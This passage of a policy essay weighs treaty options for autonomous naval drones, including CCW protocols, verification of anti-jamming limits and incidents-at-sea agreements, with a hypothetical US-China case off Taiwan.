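Unlike encounter rules, a treaty would bind future governments and apply to other countries, including any that buy American or Chinese drones. The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive without any other country's consent. Campaigners also argue that people should decide when to take a human life, however accurate the machine is, and a rule about radio frequencies does not address that.

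The convention has produced useful limits before. In 1995 its members banned lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, before any army had used them widely. A year later they agreed that scatterable anti-personnel mines must destroy or deactivate themselves after a set period. The United States and China have both accepted these rules. A timer for weapons that lose contact would extend a principle both countries already apply to some mines.

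CNAS thinks limits on autonomous weapons themselves are unlikely to succeed. Both militaries plan to use them in large numbers, some existing missiles come close to the definition, and a software change can turn a remotely piloted boat into an autonomous one. Some lawyers also argue that machines could be more accurate than frightened soldiers and that refusing to use them might lead to more civilian deaths. These are strong objections to banning a type of boat, but weaker ones to a treaty that regulates conduct, for example by forbidding a machine to attack a crewed ship unless a person has chosen that ship.

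The more a government could gain by cheating on such a rule, the more verification the rule needs. Armies accept a ban on killing prisoners although no inspector can check their intentions in advance, partly because killing prisoners rarely helps to win a battle. But a fleet that can keep fighting when jammed could have a large advantage over one that can't. Each government would worry that the other had kept this ability, and a treaty that depended on good faith would come under the most strain just before a war.

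Narrower measures have a mixed record too. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea. CNAS credits it with making collisions rarer and less serious, but Soviet warships still bumped American ones in the 1980s. India and China agreed to limit weapons and troops along their disputed border, but their soldiers killed each other there in 2020. They fought with fists and clubs rather than guns, so the agreements may still have saved lives.

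Some campaigners want to leave the convention and negotiate elsewhere, as governments did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. That route avoids the veto, but the United States, China and Russia never joined the mine treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might discourage other countries from buying them, but it would not bind either fleet off Taiwan.

In the worked case, the narrower measures could take effect sooner than a new protocol on autonomous weapons. The ban on blinding lasers took almost three years to enter into force, and the United States did not join until 2009. If countries adopted the new protocol in November 2028 and it took as long, it would enter into force around August 2031, ten months after the shooting. Indo-Pacific Command can change its own rules in 2028, and the two governments could extend the 2014 memorandum to uncrewed vessels as soon as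 they agreed on the wording.

The Geneva talks are still worth American effort, since both countries will probably have more of these weapons in the 2030s. China prefers multilateral verification, so it may be more willing to discuss recordings and timers there than in a bilateral meeting. The United States could propose whatever limits it has already adopted for its own vessels as a common standard. It would give up little by doing so, and the proposal would test whether China wants more than a ban on weapons that nobody plans to build.
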